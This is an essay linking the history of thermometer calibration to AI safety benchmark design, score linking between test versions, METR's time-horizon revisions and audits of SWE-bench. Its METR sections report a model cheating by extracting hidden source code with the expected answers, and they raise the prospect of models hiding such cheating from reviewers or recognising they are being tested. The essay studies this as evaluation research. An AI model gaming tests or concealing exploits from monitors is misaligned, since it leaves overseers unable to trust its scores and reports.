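Two fixed points on a thermometer don't establish whether the readings between them are correct. The maker marks 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divides the tube into a hundred equal parts, which assumes that the fluid expands evenly. When a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26, so at most one of them can be right.

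De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. When the calculation gave 40, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. Two theories of heat that soon became current implied that this was wrong. According to one, the true temperature of his mixtures was higher than he had calculated, and according to the other it was lower. Nobody could settle the question without a thermometer they already trusted.

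### Regnault's comparability test

The French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, set a less demanding requirement. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with one another, which he called comparability. To test a type of thermometer, he varied something about it that shouldn't affect the reading and checked whether the readings differed.

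For mercury, he varied the glass. The instruments agreed at 0°C and 100°C, but not at higher temperatures:

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. One instrument held air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and another held thinner air at 583 millimetres. Their readings never differed by more than 0.29°C at temperatures up to about 340°C. He decided to use only the air thermometer above 100°C.

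A supporter of mercury could accept this test, because it assumes nothing about which fluid expands evenly. That makes comparability a neutral standard in the sense used earlier. The test does assume that an object has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the principle of single value. He thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it, but that we couldn't accept a property as real if it violated the principle.

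Regnault's test can count against a type of thermometer, but it can't show that any type is right. Several types might each pass and still disagree with one another, or every type might fail. When Regnault compared air thermometers with ones filled with a different gas, the readings differed by up to 2.95°C. He could also have kept finding new things to vary. Granados Mateo says Regnault had to judge at some point that the agreement was good enough to work with.

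An evaluator could run the same test on both versions of the invented benchmark. Suppose three teams, following the same instructions, each write 1,000 single requests and 1,000 long conversations. Model A refuses 95%, 81% and 70% of the three teams' requests, but scores 60%, 61% and 59% on their conversations. Supporters of single requests should be worried, because the result depends heavily on who wrote the requests. But they can still suspect that the long conversations measure memory, because a test of memory could be just as consistent.

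### Starting from a standard that may be wrong

Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. Researchers provisionally accept a standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. They don't need to prove the first standard, but they have to be willing to revise it.

One of his examples involves Fahrenheit, who wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The temperature of the mixing vessel affected the result. To avoid the error, he should have started with the vessel at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang's solution, as given in NYU's slides, is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that reading, and repeat.

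To see why this works, suppose the mixture would settle at 60°C if the vessel had no effect, and the vessel accounts for a fifth of the total heat capacity. If the vessel starts at temperature v, the reading is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × v. With v at 50, the reading is 58. With v at 58 it is 59.6, and then 59.92. Each round cuts the error to a fifth of what it was. The experimenter never has to know in advance that the answer is 60, and can stop when the readings barely change. (The method would fail if the answer moved between rounds, which matters for AI models.)

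Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress through iteration. In enrichment, researchers keep the old standard and refine it. Numerical thermometers kept the order from hot to cold that thermoscopes gave, and added the size of the differences between temperatures. In self-correction, researchers use the old standard to discover that part of it is wrong. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses by looking at them through those same glasses. Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to allow for the air in its thin connecting tubes. Mercury was reliable enough at the low temperatures there, and the tubes held so little air that a small error hardly mattered.

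Evaluators can make both kinds of progress. Weidinger and colleagues, who cite Chang's work on thermometers as a model for AI evaluation, imagine a developer who learns from monitoring that a model's code works but users often misunderstand it. The developer could enrich the standard by keeping the test of whether the code works and adding a test of whether people can understand it. Evaluators can also use a test's own transcripts to correct it, if the transcripts show that the model recognised in some runs that it was being tested and the evaluators then stop counting those runs.

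A new standard should agree with most of the old one's results, because that agreement is the reason to think they measure the same thing. If the fluid in a tube had risen in snow and fallen in boiling water, people would have concluded that the tube measured something other than temperature, not that touch had been wrong about snow. Similarly, if a new safety test gave its best score to a model that provides nerve agent recipes on request, evaluators should doubt the test first. Chang gives no percentage for how much agreement is needed. He asks only for "sufficient agreement", meaning that we should respect the old standard as far as is plausible.

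A standard can drift even if each revision respects the one before it. If each revision reverses the verdicts on a different 5% of a fixed set of cases, the tenth will contradict the original on half of them. Chang accepts that people can develop the same tradition in several competing directions. So we need a reason for the reversals, as people had when the same water felt warm to one hand and cold to the other. The philosopher Matthias Michel sees a failure of this sort in psychiatry. In *Validity Drifts in Psychiatric Research*, he argues that researchers testing drugs for depression and anxiety may not be measuring those disorders at all.

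Chang counts a change as progress if it enhances a recognised epistemic virtue, such as accuracy, scope or simplicity. Like Laudan, he rejects truth as the measure of progress because nobody could tell how close they had come to it. People can therefore assess progress by his standard, but his virtues include Kuhn's five values, which people can weigh differently.

### Coherence and its limits

Chang's history fits a wider view of measurement, called the model-based view, which the philosopher Eran Tal surveys in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. On this view, an instrument gives only an indication, such as a digit on a display. To turn this into a claim about the object, with an estimate of the uncertainty, we need a model, which is a set of simplifying assumptions about the object, the instrument and the environment.

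The same indications can therefore support different results. In the simulated office described earlier, evaluators who assume that recognising the test does not affect behaviour will estimate a harm rate of 0.3%. Those who assume that only runs without that recognition resemble ordinary use will estimate 1.5%.

Supporters of the model-based view choose between assumptions by looking for two kinds of coherence. First, the assumptions should fit what we already know about the quantity, which helps to show that we are measuring the right thing. Second, the results should agree across different instruments, environments and models of the measurement, which helps to show that they come from the object rather than the instrument. The circularity is a fatal problem only for someone who insists on starting without presuppositions.

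The second kind of coherence goes further than Regnault's comparisons within one type. In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which works by an electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers read within half a degree of that, as NYU reports. Air, alcohol and electric thermometers work differently enough that they are unlikely to share an error. Later, William Thomson defined an absolute scale from the theory of heat. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, his experiments with James Joule established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice. Regnault had good reasons for choosing air, but this support came only afterwards.

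AI evaluators have started to look for coherence too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recommends the formal models psychologists use to refine tests. It also suggests that combining many separate measurements should give a better estimate, even if individual benchmarks have problems. This works if the errors are independent, but Tal warns in the entry that measurements may all share a bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

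*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), for example, tested AI agents on questions that came with scientific data, then withdrew the data or reversed what it showed. The agents often kept their original answers. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models averaged 95% accuracy, but only 41% when answers also had to depend on the evidence to count as correct. Benchmark scoring and language models acting as judges both still rewarded the unchanged answers, so the two measures agreed without detecting whether the agents had used the data. The experiments revealed the problem by changing the data, which should have affected the answers, whereas Regnault had changed things that shouldn't have affected his results.

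Coherence may also be all that can be checked when a question has no correct answer. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) had language models answer a survey about the value of cleaner water and checked whether their answers followed economic theory, for instance whether demand fell as the price rose. Two older models failed this basic check at a household income of $75,000. The two newest passed every theoretical check that Alexander and Kling could score, but diverged on a check of whether different measures agree. Alexander and Kling stress that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

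### Developers train towards tests

The most serious difference between thermometry and AI safety is that a developer that knows which test its model has to pass can train the model to pass it, and the score may rise while the risk stays the same. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a critic who blames "endless benchmark targeting" for producing language models with plenty of capability but no intelligence.

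Measurement can disturb physical objects too. De Luc couldn't put a thermometer into his airless water without letting air back in, so he had to put it in the flask before shaking the air out. The water didn't adapt to his new method, but when evaluators correct a safety test, they give the developer a new target, so the quantity they are trying to measure may change between rounds.

Training towards a test does no harm if the test tracks the danger well, since a higher score then means a safer model. If the test tracks it poorly, Regnault's method can help to expose the problem. Evaluators can write a second set of questions to the same instructions as the published set and keep it secret. If the model does much better on the published set, training on those questions is a likely explanation. This check fails if the developer has also trained on the secret set, or if the model recognises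 both sets as tests, because the scores will then agree even if both are wrong.

So evaluators need some evidence that developers can't easily train towards. Weidinger and colleagues propose comparing pre-release test results with monitoring after release, and point to medicine, where reports of device failures have led to new guidelines for trials. Monitoring records can serve the same purpose as Pouillet's thermocouple, which was a different kind of instrument with different faults. They are less reliable than a thermocouple, because monitors can miss harm and a developer could discourage people from reporting it. I still expect a test and a good set of misuse records to share fewer errors than two tests of similar design.

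### Does safety hold still?

Thermometers also had something stable to converge on, because gases expand in regular ways whatever anyone thinks about temperature. Nguyen points out that "intelligence" doesn't work like "mass" or "charge" in physics, and that people changed what they counted as intelligence as AI systems succeeded at hard tasks. "Safety" may be no more stable than "intelligence". Generative models can also produce different answers to the same question, and people use them for purposes that nobody listed in advance.

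Scientists had to work to find stable reference points for temperature. Water boils at 100°C only under certain conditions, which took them a century to identify. AI evaluators can also specify the conditions of their tests. A model's individual answers may vary, but the share of harmful answers over a stated set of tasks and users can have one definite value. *Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) argues that epistemic iteration also works outside physics, in tests of people's sense of smell. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac) argues that measurement can give limited but true knowledge of stable points in the world even though researchers revise their measures in loops.

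None of this shows that AI safety has such points. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the existence of stable hidden attributes as a hypothesis, which consistent, coherent and predictive results would support. Prediction matters most, because developers can train models to produce consistent results. The results so far give little support to a single attribute called safety. On the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied, one underlying ability explained less than half of the variation between models. Evaluators may do better to look for stable regularities in narrower properties, such as resistance to requests for weapons.

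### Values in the measure

Even perfect knowledge of how a model behaves wouldn't settle whether it is safe, because calling it safe is partly a judgement about which harms matter and how much. Tal's entry describes a similar problem in the social sciences. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt use the term "Ballung concepts" for concepts such as poverty, whose scope is fuzzy and depends on context. They think a single number loses part of such a concept's meaning, so researchers should use a table of indicators, or different measures for different purposes.

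Evaluators can follow this advice and improve the indicators one at a time. Weidinger and colleagues divide the risk of misinformation into whether a model's statements are accurate, whether people believe them, and how they spread. Evaluators can study accuracy from the model's output, but they need experiments with people to study belief and studies of the wider system to understand spread. Each of these measures can improve by iteration, and people with different values can accept the results.

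They will disagree again if a developer combines the indicators into one score, because two scores that weight insults and weapons differently can rank the same two models in opposite orders of safety. Thermometer makers also made arbitrary choices, such as where to put zero, but those were harmless. A temperature in Fahrenheit is always 9/5 of the Celsius figure plus 32, so the hotter of two baths has the higher reading on both scales.

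## How can results from two versions of a test be compared?

Evaluators can compare results from two versions of a safety test by marking the old answers again, giving the new test to the old models, or estimating a conversion from models that have taken both versions. They need these methods because, unlike Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures, the scores have no fixed conversion formula. Which methods are possible depends on what the revision changed.

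### Marking old answers again

For *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Yanru Xiao and Yifei Cai audited nine public benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. They separated revisions that let evaluators rescore old answers from those that require new answers, and set aside some proposed corrections for further review.

In one benchmark, models calculate how much tax a person owes. The instructions say to subtract line 21 of a form from line 18, and to enter zero if the result is zero or less. In one case the subtraction gives −1,090, so the right entry is 0 and the person owes $703. The program used to produce the answer key didn't apply the zero rule and calculated a refund of $387, so a model that followed the instructions was marked wrong.

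Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers in the key. The questions and the facts stayed the same, so Xiao and Cai could mark the same saved answers against both keys:

| Model | Correct by the old key | Correct by the new key |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

Because the answers are identical, the whole difference comes from the marking. Haiku gained 16 marks and lost one. The lost mark was for an answer that had matched the faulty key only because other mistakes cancelled out.

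Rescoring can also change a ranking. In a second tax benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It also rejected every answer of zero, even when zero was correct. After Xiao and Cai corrected both faults, the three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91. Luna fell from first place, ahead of two tied models, to last. Xiao and Cai don't treat the new order as a stable ranking, since they had only one answer per question from each model.

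Rescoring is cheap and exact, but it works only if somebody kept the answers.

### When models have to answer again

The benchmark with the decimal-point fault also included questions about whether a stated tax followed from a statute, but in one case the excerpt given to models left out the tax rates. Once an evaluator restores the rates, the models have to answer again. In a set of airline tasks, the rules allowed several ways to divide a passenger's baggage allowance, and a later version required models to find the cheapest. This makes the answer definite but also changes the task.

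Auditors can sometimes see that something is wrong with a test but not how to correct it. A benchmark on policy violations contained 279 groups of entries with identical text but conflicting labels. A label may be wrong, or the text may have lost a detail that distinguished the cases. An evaluator could delete these entries, but the score would then be based on a different set of entries, so Xiao and Cai want evaluators to report how many they started with and how many they kept.

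If a revision changes the test's categories, evaluators may have to treat the two versions as separate tests. Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, considers tests in which models judge photographs of streets by qualities such as comfort and accessibility. People disagree about these labels, and the communities affected might negotiate new ones. Mushkani would treat the new set of labels as a separate task, document the differences, and report results on both versions. Readers can then see what changed, but a developer that set a limit on the old version still doesn't know which limit on the new version would be equally strict.

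### Linking two versions

When educational testers replace an exam, they use linking, which means converting scores on one version into scores on another. To link two safety tests, an evaluator needs anchor models, which are models tested on both.

A simple method is to match the averages and the spreads. If a model was one standard deviation above average on the old test, the evaluator assumes that it would be one standard deviation above average on the new one. (The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average.) This gives the linear formula:

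> y = mean(Y) + [sd(Y)/sd(X)](x − mean(X))

X stands for the anchor models' old scores and Y for their new scores. The formula converts any old score x into an equivalent new score y.

Suppose a developer measures how often attackers get harmful help from its models, so a lower score is better. It has replaced its old attacks with more effective ones and run five models on both sets:

| Model | Old test | New test |
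|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 30% |
| Q | 20% | 38% |
| R | 30% | 54% |
| S | 40% | 62% |
| T | 50% | 76% |
| Average | 30% | 52% |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 16.5 |

The developer used to withhold any model that scored above 25% on the old test. The ratio of the standard deviations is about 1.17, so an old score of 25% corresponds to 52 + 1.17 × (25 − 30), or about 46%, on the new test. A limit of 46% would therefore be about as strict as the old rule.

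Suppose the developer announces a limit of 60% on the new test. Running the formula backwards gives 30 + (60 − 52)/1.17, or about 37% on the old test. The new limit is looser, although the test is harder. Model R failed the old test with 30% and passes the new one with 54%. The developer can truthfully say that it has adopted a tougher test and still release a model that it could not have released under its old rule.

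With only five anchor models, the evaluator should check how much the result depends on any one of them. When each model is left out in turn, the converted limit stays between 45% and 47%. The formula also predicts each model's score on the new test to within 2.4 points. So the evaluator can be fairly confident that 60% is a looser limit for models like these five.

### The conditions for equating

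Educational testers reserve the word "equating" for score conversions that make it unimportant which version a student took. In *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (2000), Neil Dorans and Paul Holland discuss five conditions for equating. The two versions must measure the same construct and be equally reliable, and the conversion must be symmetric, equitable, and the same for every population.

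Symmetry means that if you convert a score to the new scale and back, you get the score you started with. The linear formula is symmetric, but ordinary regression, which predicts new scores from old ones, isn't, because it pulls every prediction towards the average. If the correlation between the two versions were 0.8, regression would turn an old score of 25% into about 47%, and that back into 26.8%.

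Equity means that nobody taking the test should have a reason to prefer one version. Suppose two versions use equally effective attacks and both fail a model if more than 25% succeed, but one has 20 attacks and the other has 500. A model ought to fail if 30% of such attacks succeed against it on average, yet it has a 42% chance of passing the short version and less than a 1% chance of passing the long one. A developer with an unsafe model would choose the short version, even though the model's average score is the same on both, so the versions also need to be equally reliable.

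An evaluator can check whether the same score conversion works for all models by calculating it separately for different groups. If 25% on the old version corresponds to 46% on the new one for chatbots but 60% for agents that can use tools, a single conversion would be wrong for at least one group.

AI safety tests will rarely meet all five conditions. For example, a test of single requests and a test of long conversations may not measure the same construct. An evaluator can still use a link to estimate roughly how strict a new limit is, but a converted score is a poor substitute for running the model on the new test.

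### When the link breaks

The linear formula uses only averages and standard deviations, so it doesn't show whether two tests rank the models in the same order. Suppose the five models had their new scores in the opposite order, with P at 76% and T at 30%. The averages and standard deviations would be the same as before, and the formula would still convert 25% into 46%. But the correlation between the tests would change from 0.99 to −0.99. The models that did best on the old test would do worst on the new one, and no limit on the new test could replace the old limit. The evaluator would discover this only by looking at each model's scores on both tests.

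Real tests usually disagree less than that. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between results from single messages and results from conversations. A correlation that high would support a rough comparison of limits, but several models would still rank in a different order.

A formula that links scores on the two tests can work for all the anchor models and still fail for a new kind of model. Suppose model U scores 20% on the old test. The formula predicts about 40% on the new one, which is below 46%, but U actually scores 70%. Perhaps its developer trained it on the old attacks after they became public, whereas the anchors were trained before then. The formula was accurate for models without that training. Evaluators most need to know about the newest models, which may also differ most from the anchors.

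The formula is also unreliable outside the range of the anchors. It converts an old score of 75% into more than 104%, which is impossible. It converts an old score of 0%, meaning the model resisted every attack, into 17%, but no anchor had an old score near 0%.

### METR's change of suite

METR has revised a much-quoted measure of AI ability several times and published results from before and after the revisions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work by itself. In a note for METR (January 2026), one of the paper's lead authors complained that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

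In January METR (2026) replaced the original suite of 170 tasks with *Time Horizon 1.1*, which has 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily game them. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

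METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too old to use the new tools without major changes. METR's comparison gives both figures for seven models:

| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
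| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The seven models kept the same order, but the changes are too uneven for a simple conversion. Linking the two versions by applying the linear formula to the logarithms of these figures would convert Opus 4.5's original 289 minutes into nearly 450, far from the 320 that METR measured by running the model again.

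METR had also changed the software that runs the tests, so it measured the effect of that change separately by running five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 122 to 164. Two of the five models did significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall change, and that most of it came from the new tasks and chance variation between runs.

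The revision also made AI progress look faster. On the original suite, time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023. On the new suite, they doubled every 131 days for the same models, because the estimates for old models fell and those for recent models rose. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, treats this as the update's most relevant news for people who follow AI. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall, and worth the slight change in what it measures.

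Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both suites. This agreement is weaker than it looks because METR hadn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their original scores in both trends.

### A mistake in the calculation

About a month after releasing *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR changed the figures again, this time without running any models. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation included a term that penalised steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's time horizon, so a curve that is too flat crosses 50% at too long a task length. For weak models, the estimated horizon was too short.

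METR corrected the mistake on 3 March. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. In Xiao and Cai's terms, this revision only needed rescoring. The 320-minute figure for Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so anyone who compares January's figures with later ones will underestimate how much models improved in between.

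The same post shows how much the results can depend on other choices. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's score as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the model's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that a small number of tasks influenced this result. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

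These choices matter most for the strongest models, because they fail few of the suite's tasks. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that the new suite was already nearly saturated. Since May, METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Three scores for one model

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. By cheating METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

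| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for models with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not require them by METR's standard method but would by the other two methods.

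This is also a case of rescoring, since the runs are the same in all three rows, but there is no mistake in an answer key to correct. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the test is meant to measure whether a model can do the work as instructed. If the test is meant to measure whether the model can get a result by any available means, a successful exploit is evidence of ability. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between these purposes, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

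The 11.3-hour figure is the natural one to compare with earlier models' results, because METR scored those models by the same method. The comparison still assumes that METR catches cheating equally well in every model. METR searches the runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people then review the suspicious ones. If a newer model hid its cheating better, METR would count more of its exploits as successes, and its score would rise without any change to the written rule. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

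*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

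Longer programming tasks would let METR measure stronger models on much the same ability as before. Tasks that depend on judgement are harder to link to the earlier suites, because a model might get much better at programming but hardly improve at choosing a research question. METR could still use anchor models to calculate an average and a standard deviation for a combined score, but the two versions would no longer measure the same ability.

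### What a conversion can't decide

Even a perfect link only converts scores on one test into scores on another. In the invented example, it shows that a limit of 60% on the new test is about as strict as 37% on the old one, but not that the old attacks resembled those of real attackers or that 25% was a sensible limit. The old rule may have kept useful models off the market for no good reason, or it may already have been too loose.

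Even when two tests use the same unit, it can be unclear how their results compare. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), like METR, measures tasks by the hours of human work they require. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In June, METR's standard method had already given GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data like OpenAI's, that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in real work, which is messier than a benchmark.

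METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. But it can give the same tasks to models from different companies, whereas OpenAI's figures describe the work of one company. If someone ran the same models on both sets of tasks, they might find that ten hours on METR's tasks corresponded to two on OpenAI's. Naam and METR could both accept that conversion and still disagree about which figure a safety threshold should use.

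## What makes a replacement benchmark better than the one it replaces?

A new benchmark is better than the one it replaces if it gives evaluators more accurate evidence about what they were trying to measure. Builders usually defend a new benchmark by pointing to a fault in the old one. Models may score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them (saturation), or they may have seen the questions in training. The answer key may be wrong, the test may measure the wrong thing, or models may recognise it as a test. Any of these can be a good reason to drop a benchmark, but none of them shows that the replacement is better. OpenAI had this problem with a coding benchmark it used in its safety evaluations.

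### SWE-bench and its first repair

SWE-bench, which came out in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software problems. It uses problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects and the tests that the projects' programmers wrote to check their own fixes. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy the tests, which it never sees.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench under its Preparedness Framework, as one of several tests for the Medium level of a category then called Model Autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why the company repaired the benchmark first. In one task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't read, so a model could fix the problem and still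 fail the test.

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new version.

The score could have risen just because OpenAI had kept the easy tasks. To check, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for them. Scores had also risen within the groups, as we would expect if OpenAI had removed impossible tasks and not merely hard ones. Supporters of the original benchmark could accept this argument, since they did not want it to fail correct solutions. The researchers who created SWE-bench also worked on the new version.

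### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. Either the models had reached their limits or the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

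The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and a model with 80.9% would have almost no room to improve. Nobody could have seen this saturation from the scores alone.

OpenAI also looked for signs that the tasks had leaked. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over 15 turns. All three could recite details of some tasks or their official solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description left out. GPT-5.2 mentioned this setting, which came from a later release of the software, in its written reasoning.

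This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points they gained. Unfair tests make a model look less able than it is, while leaked answers make it look more able. When a benchmark measures dangerous abilities, unfair tests are the bigger worry, because a developer might not notice that a model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Until better tests were ready, it recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

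### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI had some evidence for recommending SWE-bench Pro. Its check for leaks found fewer and milder cases than in the old benchmark, and no model recited a complete solution. But the February post describes no comparable review of SWE-bench Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of the case against the old benchmark.

OpenAI published such a review in July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 tasks broken. A review by engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, in many cases because the tests again require details that the description doesn't mention.

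The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. A model scoring 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. If the engineers are right that only 482 tasks were sound, at least 105 of the tasks it passed were broken. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

Audits found that 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, against 16% in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it replaced, but these figures can't be compared to tell which had the better answer key. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tasks with lenient tests. OpenAI had good reasons to drop SWE-bench Verified but weaker ones to recommend SWE-bench Pro. It could have strengthened the case for SWE-bench Pro by running the same audit on both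 benchmarks before the switch.

The faults probably didn't change how OpenAI classified o3. The *o3 and o4 mini system card*, the safety document OpenAI published with those models, uses SWE-bench Verified as one of five evaluations for AI self-improvement. A version of o3 trained to be helpful without refusing scored 71% on the 477 tasks OpenAI could run. OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached the High threshold, because these tasks are much simpler than a research assistant's work and the models did poorly on more open-ended ones. For example, o3 scored 18% on a test of reproducing published AI research.

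### Does a safety test measure safety?

People agreed fairly easily on what was wrong with SWE-bench because they can check whether code solves a problem. A benchmark builder who says an old test measures the wrong thing needs a different kind of evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) advises evaluators to first decide whether their claim is about a criterion, which they can observe, or a construct, which they have to infer. "This model refused 95% of these requests" is a claim about a criterion, whereas "This model resists misuse" is about a construct. The refusals support the second claim only if the model responds similarly when people actually try to misuse it.

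In a review published in January 2026, Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for risks their builders defined in advance, and 68% use single, isolated exchanges. In 79%, the result is mainly or only a pass rate, so an insult can count as much as a recipe for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as rough.

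These figures show that many tests differ from real use, but such tests can still rank models correctly. Anyone replacing a test should show that the new one predicts harm better. As a step toward this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 4.9% of its hateful or toxic ones. In a large collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. Multiplying gives about one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference compared with twofold on the benchmark. An evaluator could check these predictions against monitoring records.

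### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability and found that scores on many of the benchmarks rose with capability. On those benchmarks, a developer could make its next model look safer just by making it more capable.

A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. A model has to understand a request to tell whether it is harmful, so more capable models may be safer in some respects. But if capability explains nearly all of the variation in scores, a developer can't use its model's score as evidence that its safety work achieved anything.

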